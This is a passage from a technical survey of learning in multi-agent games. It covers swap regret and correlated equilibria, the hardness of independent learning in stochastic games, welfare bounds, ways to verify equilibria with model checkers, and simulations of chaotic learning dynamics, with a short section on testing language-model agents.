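A CCE can consist entirely of *strictly dominated* actions, meaning actions for which some alternative earns more whatever the other agent does. Suppose that two agents earn 1 each if they go to the same one of two meeting places, and nothing otherwise. Each can walk for free or take a taxi, which costs 0.1. Taking a taxi is strictly dominated by walking to the same destination. If both take taxis to one place in odd rounds and to the other in even rounds, each earns 0.9 per round. No fixed choice would have earned more than 0.5 per round on average, so this history is a CCE.

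*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents using uncoupled no-regret algorithms can all play strictly dominated strategies in every round while their average regret falls in proportion to 1/T. This can happen even in well-structured games, such as congestion games with linear costs. However, Piliouras and colleagues chose the algorithms specifically to cycle through dominated strategies. Multiplicative weights would eliminate those strategies. For example, if taking a taxi to a place always costs 0.1 more than walking there, an agent with learning rate η multiplies its probability of taking the taxi, relative to walking, by e^(−0.1η) every round, so that probability approaches zero. A developer who knows the agents' learning rule can therefore guarantee more about their behavior than one who knows only that their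 regret is low.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure that detects the wasted taxi fares. It compares an agent's earnings with what it would have earned by applying one fixed replacement rule φ to all its past choices:

SwapReg_i(T) = max_φ Σₜ Σ_a pₜ(a) · [u_i(φ(a), xᵗ_−i) − u_i(a, xᵗ_−i)],

where pₜ(a) is the probability with which the agent played action a in round t. In the taxi example, the best rule replaces each ride with a walk to the same place. It gains 0.1 per round, so the average swap regret is 0.1.

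If every agent's average swap regret tends to zero, play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each agent its own part, and no agent can gain by replacing any recommendation with another action. The mediator therefore never recommends a strictly dominated action. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) also cites proofs that a strategic opponent can exploit some learners with low ordinary regret, but not learners with low swap regret.

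Until 2023, the best algorithms needed about N ln(N)/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret below ε, N times as many as for ordinary regret. Peng and Rubinstein reduced this to (ln(N)/ε)^O(1/ε). Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues independently found a very similar algorithm, TreeSwap, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023).

TreeSwap runs d copies of an ordinary no-regret learner on different timescales. If that learner needs M rounds to reach an average regret of ε, the slowest copy changes its strategy every M^(d−1) rounds, the next every M^(d−2) rounds, and so on down to the fastest, which changes every round. Each copy restarts whenever the next slower one changes, and the agent plays the average of all d strategies.

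While one copy's strategy stays fixed, no replacement rule can earn more from it than the best single action over that period. The next faster copy earns almost as much as that action, so replacing one copy's choices would earn little more than the next copy already does. When these comparisons are added up, most terms cancel and leave a remainder of at most 1/d, so the average swap regret is at most ε + 1/d after M^d rounds.

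The improvement matters only when the number of actions is enormous. Ignoring constant factors, with a million actions and a target of 0.2, the older algorithms need about 350 million rounds and TreeSwap more than 10^31. With 10^100 actions and a target of 0.5, TreeSwap needs about 2 × 10^14 rounds and the older algorithms more than 10^100. Sequential games like poker can have this many actions because a strategy must specify what to do in every situation. Dagan and colleagues proved that learners cannot avoid this trade-off. With N actions and a target of ε, the number of rounds must be either nearly proportional to N/ε² or exponential in some power of 1/ε.

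The new algorithms also show that approximate correlated equilibria can take much less communication to find than approximate Nash equilibria. For a fixed error, two agents with N actions each can find an approximate correlated equilibrium by exchanging a number of bits that grows only as a power of log N. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can require almost N² bits.

Later work found that the problem becomes hard again when high precision is required. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which a strategy is a point in d-dimensional space, such as a division of a budget among d projects. In one example, agent 1 wants to match agent 2's point, and agent 2 wants to play f(x), where x is agent 1's point and f is a given function. A Nash equilibrium is then a fixed point of f. A correlated equilibrium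 corresponds to a finite set of points, each a weighted average of f's values at points in the set. Finding a small set of this kind is PPAD-hard, even when the allowed error shrinks only polynomially in d.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, that every learning algorithm needs a number of rounds exponential in d to guarantee polynomially small average swap regret in such games. It remains open whether some other kind of algorithm could quickly compute precise correlated equilibria in sequential games given as trees.

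One way around these results is to allow only simple replacement rules. Under *linear swap regret*, the replacement must be a linear function of the original strategy. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) improves on an earlier algorithm whose total linear swap regret grew as d⁴√T and proves that no learner can do better than order d√T.

Play can be unpredictable even when agents have low swap regret. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six agents and two actions each in which replicator dynamics is chaotic, yet average swap regret falls in proportion to 1/T and the agents' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The chaos requires an exactly symmetric start. In simulations, tiny asymmetries in the starting point led the agents into cycles that differed with the exact asymmetry.

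### Why independent learning is harder with many states

In a stochastic game, agents can learn over T episodes of H steps each. An agent chooses a whole strategy for each episode, and its regret is how much more total reward it would have received by using the best single strategy in every episode. That strategy's actions may depend on everything the agent has seen so far in the episode.

In principle, one could treat each strategy as an action in a giant one-shot game and use multiplicative weights. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies, but with ten states, two actions and ten steps, that logarithm already exceeds 500 billion. Foster and colleagues proved that no efficient method can achieve low regret for every agent in general:

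| Agents | Strategies allowed | What is impossible in general | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Depend on the state and step number | Low regret for both in polynomial time | P ≠ PPAD |
| 3 | Any that a small program can carry out | Low regret for all in polynomial time | Randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems quickly |
| m, in an unknown game | Any | Low regret for all without exponentially many queries in m | None |

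The results for two and three agents hold even if a single program is given the whole game and sets every agent's strategy, as long as the agents randomise independently.

In the proof for two agents, the agents play the game in a payoff table H times per episode. Suppose an algorithm produces a list of T strategy pairs with low regret for both agents. Playing a randomly chosen pair from the list is then an approximate CCE. An agent that knows the list but not which pair was drawn can estimate the pair from its opponent's first few actions, then best-respond for the rest of the episode. The number of observations it needs grows only with log T, so most of the episode remains. But no agent can gain much by deviating from an approximate CCE. At some step, the two agents' strategies must therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original table, and checking every step and state of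 every pair will find it.

If strategies can depend on the full history, the opponent could notice this behavior and punish it. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third agent, the *kibitzer*, who picks one of the other two and suggests an action. The kibitzer earns whatever that agent would have gained by taking the advice, and that agent loses the same amount. The others cannot punish the kibitzer effectively, because it can always secure a payoff of at least zero.

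These results are consistent with the fact that backward induction finds a CCE in polynomial time when strategies can depend on the step number, because backward induction relies on shared randomness at every step. A plan with a fresh public coin toss at each of 50 steps has 2^50 possible sequences of tosses, or about 10^15. A history of T episodes without a public coin contains only T strategy combinations. If T is small, an agent can recognise the combination in use from the first few steps and predict what follows.

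Another way to avoid the hardness result is to weaken the standard of comparison. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm by Erez and colleagues that achieves low regret against strategies that depend only on the state and step number. An agent can meet this standard and still miss obvious improvements. In a two-step example with one state, agent 2 picks 1 or 2 at random in the first step and repeats its choice in the second. Agent 1 earns 1/2 if agent 2's first choice is 1, and another 1/2 if it matches agent 2's second choice. Without memory, every strategy earns agent 1 an average of 1/2. But agent 1 can tell from its first reward what agent 2 chose, so if it remembers that reward, it can always match the second choice and earn an average of 3/4.

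### Learning with shared randomness

The *V-learning* algorithm lets agents learn a CCE of a stochastic game almost independently. For each state and step, every agent runs a separate *bandit* algorithm, a no-regret rule that uses only the payoff of the action the agent took. Here the payoff is the immediate reward plus the agent's current estimate of the next state's value.

After a polynomial number of episodes, the agents combine what they have learned by using shared random bits to pick a past episode. At each state they reach, they use the bits again to pick an earlier episode that visited the same state at the same step, and they repeat the strategies they used there. Because all the agents copy the same episode, their choices are correlated as a CCE requires. Foster and colleagues' theorem implies that, unless P = PPAD, the learning phase alone cannot guarantee low regret in every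 game.

If agents share random bits throughout, they can spend the first T^(2/3) episodes learning and then play the resulting CCE. Their total regret is of order T^(2/3). With a million episodes, the learning phase would take about 10,000.

V-learning's final plan requires the agents to remember which episode they are copying. Daskalakis and colleagues designed SPoCMAR, an algorithm whose plan depends only on the current state and step number. Earlier algorithms with this property needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with the number of agents.

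SPoCMAR works in stages. In each stage, the agents work backwards from the last step, running a bandit algorithm at every state. They treat rarely visited states as if these gave the maximum reward, which encourages exploration. They also save strategies that reach new states so that they can return there later. Learning ends when the current plan no longer reaches any new state with significant probability.

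Daskalakis and colleagues describe the number of episodes as linear in the number of agents. Their theorem gives a bound of order H¹⁰S³A/ε³, ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. With ten agents and ten actions each, the bound depends on A = 10 rather than on the ten billion joint actions. It is still too large to be practical, at about 10¹⁷ episodes for ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1.

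SPoCMAR needs shared random bits both during and after learning, though the agents never have to communicate. Agents from different developers could get these bits from a public source, but they would also all have to run the same algorithm. Like backward induction, SPoCMAR produces a CCE that depends on the step number, because finding a stationary one is PPAD-hard.

### Welfare bounds that do not need convergence

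Low regret can also limit how badly a group performs overall. Suppose that each agent has a cost c_i instead of a payoff, and let C(s) be the total cost when the agents choose the combination of actions s. Tim Roughgarden calls a game *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for every two combinations s and s*,

Σ c_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s),

where the sum runs over the agents. The left side adds up what each agent would pay if it alone switched to its part of s*.

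Let s* be the combination with the lowest total cost, and suppose that each of n agents has an average regret of at most ε. No agent's average cost is then more than ε above what it would have paid by always playing its part of s*. Adding this up over the agents and applying smoothness in every round gives

average C ≤ λ C(s*) + μ · (average C) + nε,

and therefore average C ≤ (λ C(s*) + nε) / (1 − μ). As regret disappears, the average total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum, even if the agents never stop changing their actions.

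Consider a congestion game in which using a resource costs ax + b when x agents use it, with a and b at least 0. Suppose that x agents use some resource now and y would use it in the optimal arrangement. An agent that switches to its optimal choice finds at most x + 1 users there, including itself, so the y agents would together pay at most y(a(x + 1) + b). For all whole numbers x and y that are at least 0,

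y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

The game is therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and the average total cost is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2 times the minimum.

A game with three agents and six servers reaches this limit. Each server's delay equals its number of users. The agents are arranged in a ring, and agent i can use either its own servers, H_i and G_i, or both other agents' H servers and the next agent's G server. If all three use their own servers, each has a delay of 1 + 1 = 2. If all three use the other option, every H server has two users and every G server has one, so each agent has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If only agent i then switches to its own servers, H_i has three users and G_i has two, so its delay is still 5. The second outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and its total delay is 5/2 times the minimum.

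### Doubts about welfare bounds

Piliouras and colleagues argue that learning agents would almost never reach this equilibrium. If the other two agents use their own servers with probabilities q and r, an agent reduces its expected delay by 2(q + r) by using its own, so it is indifferent only if q and r are both zero. Under replicator dynamics, if each agent starts with even a tiny chance of using its own servers, that chance grows until all three do so and their delay falls to 2. In this case, the 5/2 bound is much too pessimistic.

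In other games, the bound does not apply because it requires b to be at least 0. Suppose that a shared machine takes 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one, including setup. With x tasks, the delay is 2x − 1, which is positive and increasing for x ≥ 1, but b is −1. Piliouras and colleagues construct two-agent games with positive, increasing costs of this form in which each agent's cost is 1 in one equilibrium and w in another, where w can be arbitrarily large. Adding the same positive constant to every cost would bring the ratio closer to 1 without changing anyone's incentives. A low ratio may therefore reflect how the analyst measures costs rather than how well the agents behave.

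Looking at typical outcomes instead of the worst equilibrium helps only partly. In these two-agent games, agents that start from random strategies end up with at most twice the minimum cost on average. But Piliouras and colleagues show that subtracting a constant from the costs can make the average ratio of the agents' cost to the minimum arbitrarily large.

In large populations, learning can also produce much worse outcomes than the equilibrium. Suppose many drivers choose between two identical roads, where the delay is x^p if a fraction x of them take that road. The only equilibrium is an even split, which also minimizes the average delay. But if drivers use multiplicative weights with a large enough fixed step size, they overreact to each day's delays, and most of them switch roads every day. In the extreme case, all of them take the same road and have a delay of 1, which is 2^p times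 the delay of (1/2)^p under an even split, or 16 times for p = 4.

This does not contradict the smoothness argument, because the drivers have high regret. A driver who stayed on one road would have a delay of 1 on half the days and almost none on the others. But the example does show that low regret can be hard to guarantee. Agents must scale their step size to the worst possible delay, which makes them respond very slowly to ordinary delays. Piliouras and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect independent agents to coordinate this tuning. A developer who relies on a welfare bound should therefore measure the agents' regret instead of assuming it is low because they use a standard algorithm.

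### Paying learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

A regulator that can pay the agents can influence which outcome they reach. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies a mediator that adds payments to no-regret learners' rewards. With unlimited money, the mediator could pay them to do anything. The harder goal is to bring them to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round shrinks to zero.

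In the seasonal fishery, a regulator could pay an agent 0.20 whenever it fishes lightly and the other fishes heavily. Against a heavy fisher, light fishing would then earn 0.40 instead of 0.20, while heavy fishing would earn 0.33. Against a light fisher, light fishing would still earn 0.50 and heavy fishing 0.40. Light fishing would now be better by at least 0.067 whatever the other agent does, so each season of heavy fishing would add at least 0.067 to an agent's regret. An agent with total regret R could therefore fish heavily in at most 15R seasons.

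With multiplicative weights and a well-chosen step size, R is at most about 590 after a million seasons. Each agent fishes heavily in fewer than 9,000 of those seasons. The regulator pays each agent less than 1,800 in total, compared with the 500,000 each would earn if both always fished lightly. Once both agents fish lightly, the regulator pays nothing, but the promise of payment still makes light fishing the better choice.

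This approach works for pure equilibria in one-shot games, with a fixed limit on the payment in any round. It also works in sequential games if the mediator can see the agents' complete strategies. If the mediator sees only what happens in each round, it cannot reward agents for how they would have behaved in situations that did not arise. Steering with a fixed limit per round is then impossible in general, even towards the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

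Steering becomes possible again if the limit can grow in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds. The average payment and the distance from the target then both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/8). Reducing them by a factor of 10 therefore takes 100 million times as many rounds.

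## Checking one particular set of agents

A developer with a fixed set of trained agents only has to check whether the agents' strategies already form an equilibrium, which is usually much easier than finding one. A search for an equilibrium can cycle because each agent's best strategy depends on everyone else's. To check a given set of strategies, the developer fixes all of them except one, which leaves the remaining agent with an ordinary Markov decision process. Solving it gives the most that this agent could earn with any strategy, which the developer compares with what the agent earns now. The largest gain available to any agent, often called the *exploitability* of the strategies, is the smallest ε for which they form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

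### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two agents choose at every step whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Permanent cooperation therefore gives each agent a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, without normalizing by (1 − γ).

Suppose agent 2 cooperates whatever happens. Agent 1 could then earn 5 at every step by always defecting, for a total of 50. The gain is 20, so the check fails.

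Now suppose agent 2 cooperates until agent 1 defects, and then defects forever. Agent 1's decision process has two states, "trusted" and "punished". In the punished state, its best option is to defect, which earns 1 per step and is worth 10. If it defects while trusted, it gets 5 immediately and 0.9 × 10 = 9 later, a total of 14. Cooperating is worth 30, so the check passes. If both agents use this strategy, the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

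If agent 1 cooperates, play is the same in both cases, with cooperation at every step, so a developer who looks only at past behavior can't tell whether the agents are in equilibrium. The check requires their full strategies, including their responses to events that have never happened.

The check also works for agents with longer memories. Zhu and Lin (2026) proved in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* that if the other agents remember only the last K steps, some deterministic strategy with the same memory is a best response. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action, needs only one step of memory. Against it, permanent defection is worth 14 and alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 26.3, so cooperation is still best. But the decision process grows quickly with memory. The prisoner's dilemma has four joint actions per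 step, so there are about a million possible histories of 10 steps and a trillion of 20.

A best response can be much harder to find if the opponent draws its strategy at random before play begins, as when an operator assigns each customer one of several models. The agent must work out which strategy it is facing. Zhu and Lin show that finding a best response in this setting is as hard as a type of planning problem with hidden information that may have no general algorithm. Small cases can still be easy. If agent 2 is equally likely to be an unconditional cooperator or a permanent punisher, always defecting is worth (50 + 14)/2 = 32 on average. The check fails, even though half the possible opponents would punish defection.

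### When checking is as hard as searching

Solving a decision process takes time polynomial in the number of its states, but a process with a short description can have an enormous number of states. Ten agents, each with 100 memory states, have 10^20 joint memory states.

Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, analyse games with a fixed last step, where each agent wants to reach a goal state and uses a finite-memory strategy. They prove that checking whether the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Checking therefore takes exponential time in the worst case, and this result does not depend on any unproved assumption. Backward induction can also find an equilibrium in exponential time, so in these games checking an equilibrium is not clearly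 easier than finding one.

Subgame perfection is a stricter requirement than Nash equilibrium but, surprisingly, easier to check. Rajasekaran and Vardi place this check in PSPACE. An algorithm can test subgame perfection at each point of the game separately. A Nash equilibrium may include unwise behavior at points that play never reaches, so an algorithm checking for one has to work out the agent's best complete plan step by step.

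### Verifying a property of the equilibria

Sometimes a developer knows the agents' goals but not their strategies. *Rational verification* means checking whether a property, written as a logical formula, holds in some or all of a game's equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the property "both agents cooperate at every step" holds in some equilibria, such as the one with two permanent punishers, but not in all, because two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium. A regulator would normally want a safety property to hold in every equilibrium, since the agents might settle at any of them.

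*Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "every request eventually receives a reply". Each agent maximises the probability of satisfying its own formula. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds with probability 1 in some pure Nash equilibrium, even in turn-based games with three agents.

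Their proof simulates a two-counter machine, as the ten-player proof does, but with one pair of monitors instead of four. Temporal logic lets the same monitors work in odd and even rounds. The monitors can also watch both counters at once, because one counter is encoded as a power of 1/2 and the other as a power of 1/3. Hyland and colleagues also report problems in an earlier published proof that claimed the result for five players.

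As with constrained existence, a fixed limit on memory makes the question decidable. Checking given finite-memory strategies is decidable in every case:

| Strategies allowed | Does the property hold in some equilibrium? | Are these particular strategies an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite memory for the check, unlimited memory for the search | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, but agents see only states and not one another's actions | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
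| At most S^k memory states in a game with S states | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

2EXPTIME allows time that grows like 2^(2^n). The time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula for an agent's goal but only polynomial in the size of the agent's decision process, so simple goals take much less time to check.

Limiting memory can change the answer here too. Hyland and colleagues describe a two-agent game in which agent 2 has no chance of reaching its goal in any memoryless equilibrium. With a small amount of memory, however, there is an equilibrium in which each agent succeeds with probability 1/3.

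Another way to make the problem decidable is to ignore exact probabilities. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) considers agents that want to reach or avoid certain states, and care only whether they succeed with probability 1 or with probability above 0. Rational verification then reduces to a game between one deviating agent and a coalition of all the others that tries to punish it. The paper proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which settled an open question.

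### What model checkers can handle

A *model checker* is a program that tests a mathematical model of a system against a logical formula. PRISM-games is the main model checker for stochastic games. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that a user describes the agents, their actions and the transition probabilities, and the tool constructs the entire game before analysing it.

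The tool can check whether a group of agents can guarantee an outcome whatever the others do, for example that a drone lands safely with probability at least 0.95. It can also analyse equilibria between groups with different goals. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) added a method for two groups that act simultaneously. The method finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, exact or approximate, with the highest total payoff, but agents trained separately might reach a worse one.

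The tool finds the best equilibrium by repeatedly solving a payoff table at every state. If each group has n actions, there are (2^n − 1)² possibilities for which actions the two groups might use with positive probability, or more than 4.2 billion when n is 16. In tests by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the faster of two solvers took about 40 minutes to solve one randomly generated table of that size.

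Much larger games can be checked when they involve few choices. In later turn-based benchmarks, reported in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) took under three minutes to verify a 17,052,941-state model of a robot navigating near a human. They used decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a model only once. The older method, which stores every state separately, ran out of memory. This test concerned the probability of reaching a goal, not an equilibrium.

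He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extended PRISM-games to models whose transition probabilities are known only to within a range. Within two hours, the tool handled over 2 million states when two sides had opposed interests, but only about 0.4 million when it had to find a Nash equilibrium. But the number of states is a poor predictor of running time. With exact probabilities, a network model with 413,035 states took 4 seconds because the agents almost never had a choice, while another model with 33,886 states took 19 minutes because one group averaged almost four actions per state.

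He and Parker look for strategies that remain an equilibrium for every set of probabilities in the range. Such strategies may not exist, even if each set of probabilities has its own equilibrium. To test a candidate, the tool fixes one agent's strategy and builds a decision process for the other. The reward in this process is the gain from deviating, and the transition probabilities are those in the range that most favor the deviator. The candidate passes if neither agent's gain can exceed ε. This is the best-response check from the prisoner's dilemma, extended to allow for errors in the model.

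### Why neural agents are harder to check

Exhaustive methods do not work for large neural networks with long inputs. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs, compared with 17 million states in the robot model. Developers can instead train a new agent while keeping the others fixed, and see whether it gets a higher reward than the agent it replaces.

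Training a deviation can prove that a set of strategies is not an equilibrium, but not that it is one. The trained deviation is only one of the possible strategies, so its gain is a lower bound on exploitability.

Suppose that two agents play tit-for-tat with a discount factor of 0.6. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation is worth 7.5 and permanent defection 6.5. But an agent that alternates between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 7.8, so the strategies are not an equilibrium. A developer would miss this if the training run produced only permanent defection.

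Sampling adds a further error. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a standard statistical bound requires about 18,400 independent runs to estimate one average payoff to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. More runs make the estimate for a given deviation more precise but do not help find a better deviation.

A developer also has to decide what counts as a deviation. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium between language-model agents as a set of prompts where no agent can gain by changing only its own prompt. This definition suits an operator who can edit only the prompt, but an operator who can also retrain or replace the model might gain even when no change of prompt would help.

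Two agents that always defect pass the one-agent check, because an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing. But if both switch to cooperating, each raises its total from 10 to 30. That joint change is welcome here, but if the agents were sellers and cooperating meant keeping prices high, it would harm their customers. To rule out joint deviations, a developer would have to check groups as well as individuals. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all.

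**Continued learning.** When one agent changes its strategy, it changes the decision process that the others face, so an earlier check no longer applies. The change may be invisible at first. Two permanent punishers that keep cooperating with each other never carry out a punishment, so further training does not reinforce their ability to punish. If one of them gradually becomes an unconditional cooperator, play looks the same until the other discovers that defection is now worth 50 instead of 14.

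### Tests of language-model agents

Replacing a model can have the same effect as further learning. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compared two models from the same family and provider under identical negotiation and auction rules. Outcomes were reasonably efficient, but the models differed greatly in how closely they followed the strategies the rules were meant to encourage. One achieved perfect strategy-proofness in the auctions, a standard under which agents do not gain by misreporting what a good is worth to them. A company that upgrades its model without repeating the tests could therefore change the incentives in all its negotiations, and the communication protocol would not reveal the change.

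Some restricted settings allow an exact check. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) has language-model agents divide themselves into groups, with a model scoring how much each agent likes each possible group. A division is Nash stable if no agent would rather join another existing group or be alone. Checking a division of 20 agents into five groups takes 100 comparisons, because each agent has five alternatives. A method that looks several moves ahead and verifies each move produced stable divisions in 73.2% of cases, compared with 41.8% for ordinary prompting. Even a stable division may leave several agents with a reason to move together, and the result depends on the model continuing to score groups in the same way.

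*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) tests audits instead of verifying complete strategies. Agents attach short, structured claims about their reasoning to their actions, and auditors check a random sample of these claims. If a false claim is worth $100 to an agent and auditors catch 5% of false claims, a penalty above $2,000 makes lying unprofitable on average. These audits can continue while the agents learn, but they do not limit what an agent could gain by deviating without making a false claim.

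## Simulations of learning in randomly generated games

Worst-case proofs show that learning agents fail to reach a stable outcome in some games, but not how common those games are. To find out, researchers fill payoff tables with random numbers, run a learning rule on each table and count how often play settles. The agents in these studies play a one-shot game repeatedly, so the results do not cover games with several states.

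### Two agents with many actions

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave two agents 50 actions each and drew their payoffs from a normal distribution. A parameter Γ sets the correlation between the agents' payoffs, which are zero-sum when Γ is −1, unrelated when Γ is 0, and identical when Γ is 1.

The agents learn by *experience-weighted attraction*, a rule that economists have fitted to human play in experiments. Each agent keeps a score Q for every action and updates it after each round:

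new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + what the action would have earned on average against the other agent's current strategy.

The agent then plays each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's score and β measures how strongly the agent favors actions with high scores. The parameter α measures how quickly the agent forgets. If α is 0.01, the weight of a past round halves every 69 rounds, and if α is 0.1, it halves about every 7.

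Play usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the agents forgot quickly. When the payoffs were nearly unrelated and the agents had long memories, play usually ended in a cycle or in chaos, where tiny differences in the starting point grow until the runs look nothing alike. In the most extreme runs, an action could be very likely for a while and later have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

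Forgetting stabilises play because it makes agents respond less to payoffs. If play settles, each action's score converges to its payoff divided by α. The agent then plays each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where T = α/β. This is the usual model of imprecise choice, and agents that all choose this way are at a *quantal response equilibrium*. That equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium only if T is small compared with the differences between payoffs. Agents that forget quickly have a large T, so their play can settle easily but may be almost random.

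Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any rule. An agent that noticed its opponent moving in a simple cycle could predict the next move and exploit it. But the chaos in these games often involves so many independent variables that no realistic amount of data would be enough to predict the next move. Chaos also occurs with two actions per agent, according to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), but it involves few variables, so prediction may be feasible there.

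### More agents

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to larger groups and found the following pattern:

| How the agents' payoffs are related | Agents forget quickly | Agents forget slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Partly aligned | One resting point | Several resting points; the start determines which one the agents reach |
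| Partly opposed | One resting point | Cycles or chaos |
| Zero-sum, two agents | One resting point | One resting point, unless the agents forget nothing |
| Zero-sum, three or more agents | One resting point | Chaos |

For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that p agents settle at a single resting point only if

T > √(e(p − 1)).

The threshold is 1.65 for two agents, 4.95 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. It is measured in units of the typical spread of an agent's expected payoffs across its actions when all other agents choose uniformly at random.

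Their equations also imply that, at this threshold, each of the p agents plays an action e^(1/√(p − 1)) times as often as an average one if the action's payoff is one standard deviation above average. This ratio is 2.7 with two agents, 1.4 with ten and 1.1 with a hundred, so a hundred agents can settle in such a game only if they nearly ignore what they have learned.

The evidence for large groups comes mainly from this calculation, because the payoff tables become too large to simulate. Ten agents with ten actions each need 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five agents, with only four actions each in the five-agent games. The calculation matched the simulations well for two agents with 50 actions each, but it predicted somewhat more instability than the simulations showed for five agents. The researchers counted a run as chaotic if it had not settled or begun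 to repeat within 500,000 steps, although some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle.

### Cycles of best replies

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the payoff table that predicts whether learning will fail. They imagined two agents taking turns to play the best reply to each other's last action until they reach a pure Nash equilibrium or enter a cycle. Their predictor is the number of each agent's actions that lie on cycles, divided by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. For example, a game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle that uses two actions of each agent scores 2/3.

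The simulations tested the predictor on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per agent, starting each game from 100 random points. They covered six learning rules, including fictitious play, replicator dynamics and a rule under which each agent anticipates the other's next update. With the games grouped by their cycles and equilibria, the predictor accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often learning failed, whichever rule the agents used.

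Best-reply cycles are a less reliable predictor of whether learning will converge in a single game. Learning sometimes failed to converge in games without cycles, and fictitious play often reached a mixed equilibrium in games with cycles. When learning failed to converge, play did not usually follow the best-reply cycle closely. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that cycles are a sign of a more complicated payoff structure that makes convergence harder.

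Cycles become more common as the number of actions grows. When the agents' payoffs are unrelated, a random game has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size. But the average number of each agent's actions that lie on cycles rises from about 0.9 when each agent has five actions to 3.7 when each has 30. Pangallo and colleagues calculate that 84% of games with 30 actions contain a cycle and 36% have no pure equilibrium.

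The correlation between the agents' payoffs also affects how often best replies cycle. If both agents always receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential, so best replies cannot cycle. Opposed interests make cycles more common. With ten actions per agent and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycles.

This result is compatible with the finding that two agents settle easily when the game is nearly zero-sum, because Pangallo and colleagues' agents respond strongly to payoffs. For their version of experience-weighted attraction, T is 0.18 in the units used above, far below the threshold of 1.65 for unrelated payoffs. At such a low T, play becomes less stable as interests move from aligned to opposed, and stability returns only near the exact zero-sum case.

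### Why cycles need not trap a large group

Johnston and colleagues proved a more hopeful result: agents that best-respond or randomly stay put reach a pure equilibrium in nearly all large random games that have one. This is because nearly all these games are *connected* when there are many more agents than actions per agent. In a connected game, agents switching to best responses one at a time can get from any non-equilibrium combination of actions to every pure equilibrium.

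These games still contain many cycles. If each agent has two actions and one fixes the actions of all but two agents, the four combinations of the remaining two agents' actions form a cycle with probability 1/8. With ten agents, there are 11,520 ways to choose the two agents and fix the others' actions, so a random game contains 1,440 such cycles on average.

Two agents that enter a best-reply cycle cannot leave it. After one agent plays its best reply, only the other can gain by moving, so play can continue in only one way. In a large group, several agents could usually gain by moving. With 20 agents and two actions each, about ten would gain by switching at a typical combination of actions. If chance determines who moves, play will eventually leave any cycle that has an exit.

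The hopeful result and the simulations therefore differ in several ways:

| | Simulations of chaos and cycles | Connectivity theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Few agents, usually with many actions | Many agents with few actions |
| Pure equilibrium | Not required | Required |
| How agents change | Mostly by gradual adjustment of probabilities | By switching to a best response or randomly staying put |
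| Time allowed | Fixed number of steps | Unlimited |

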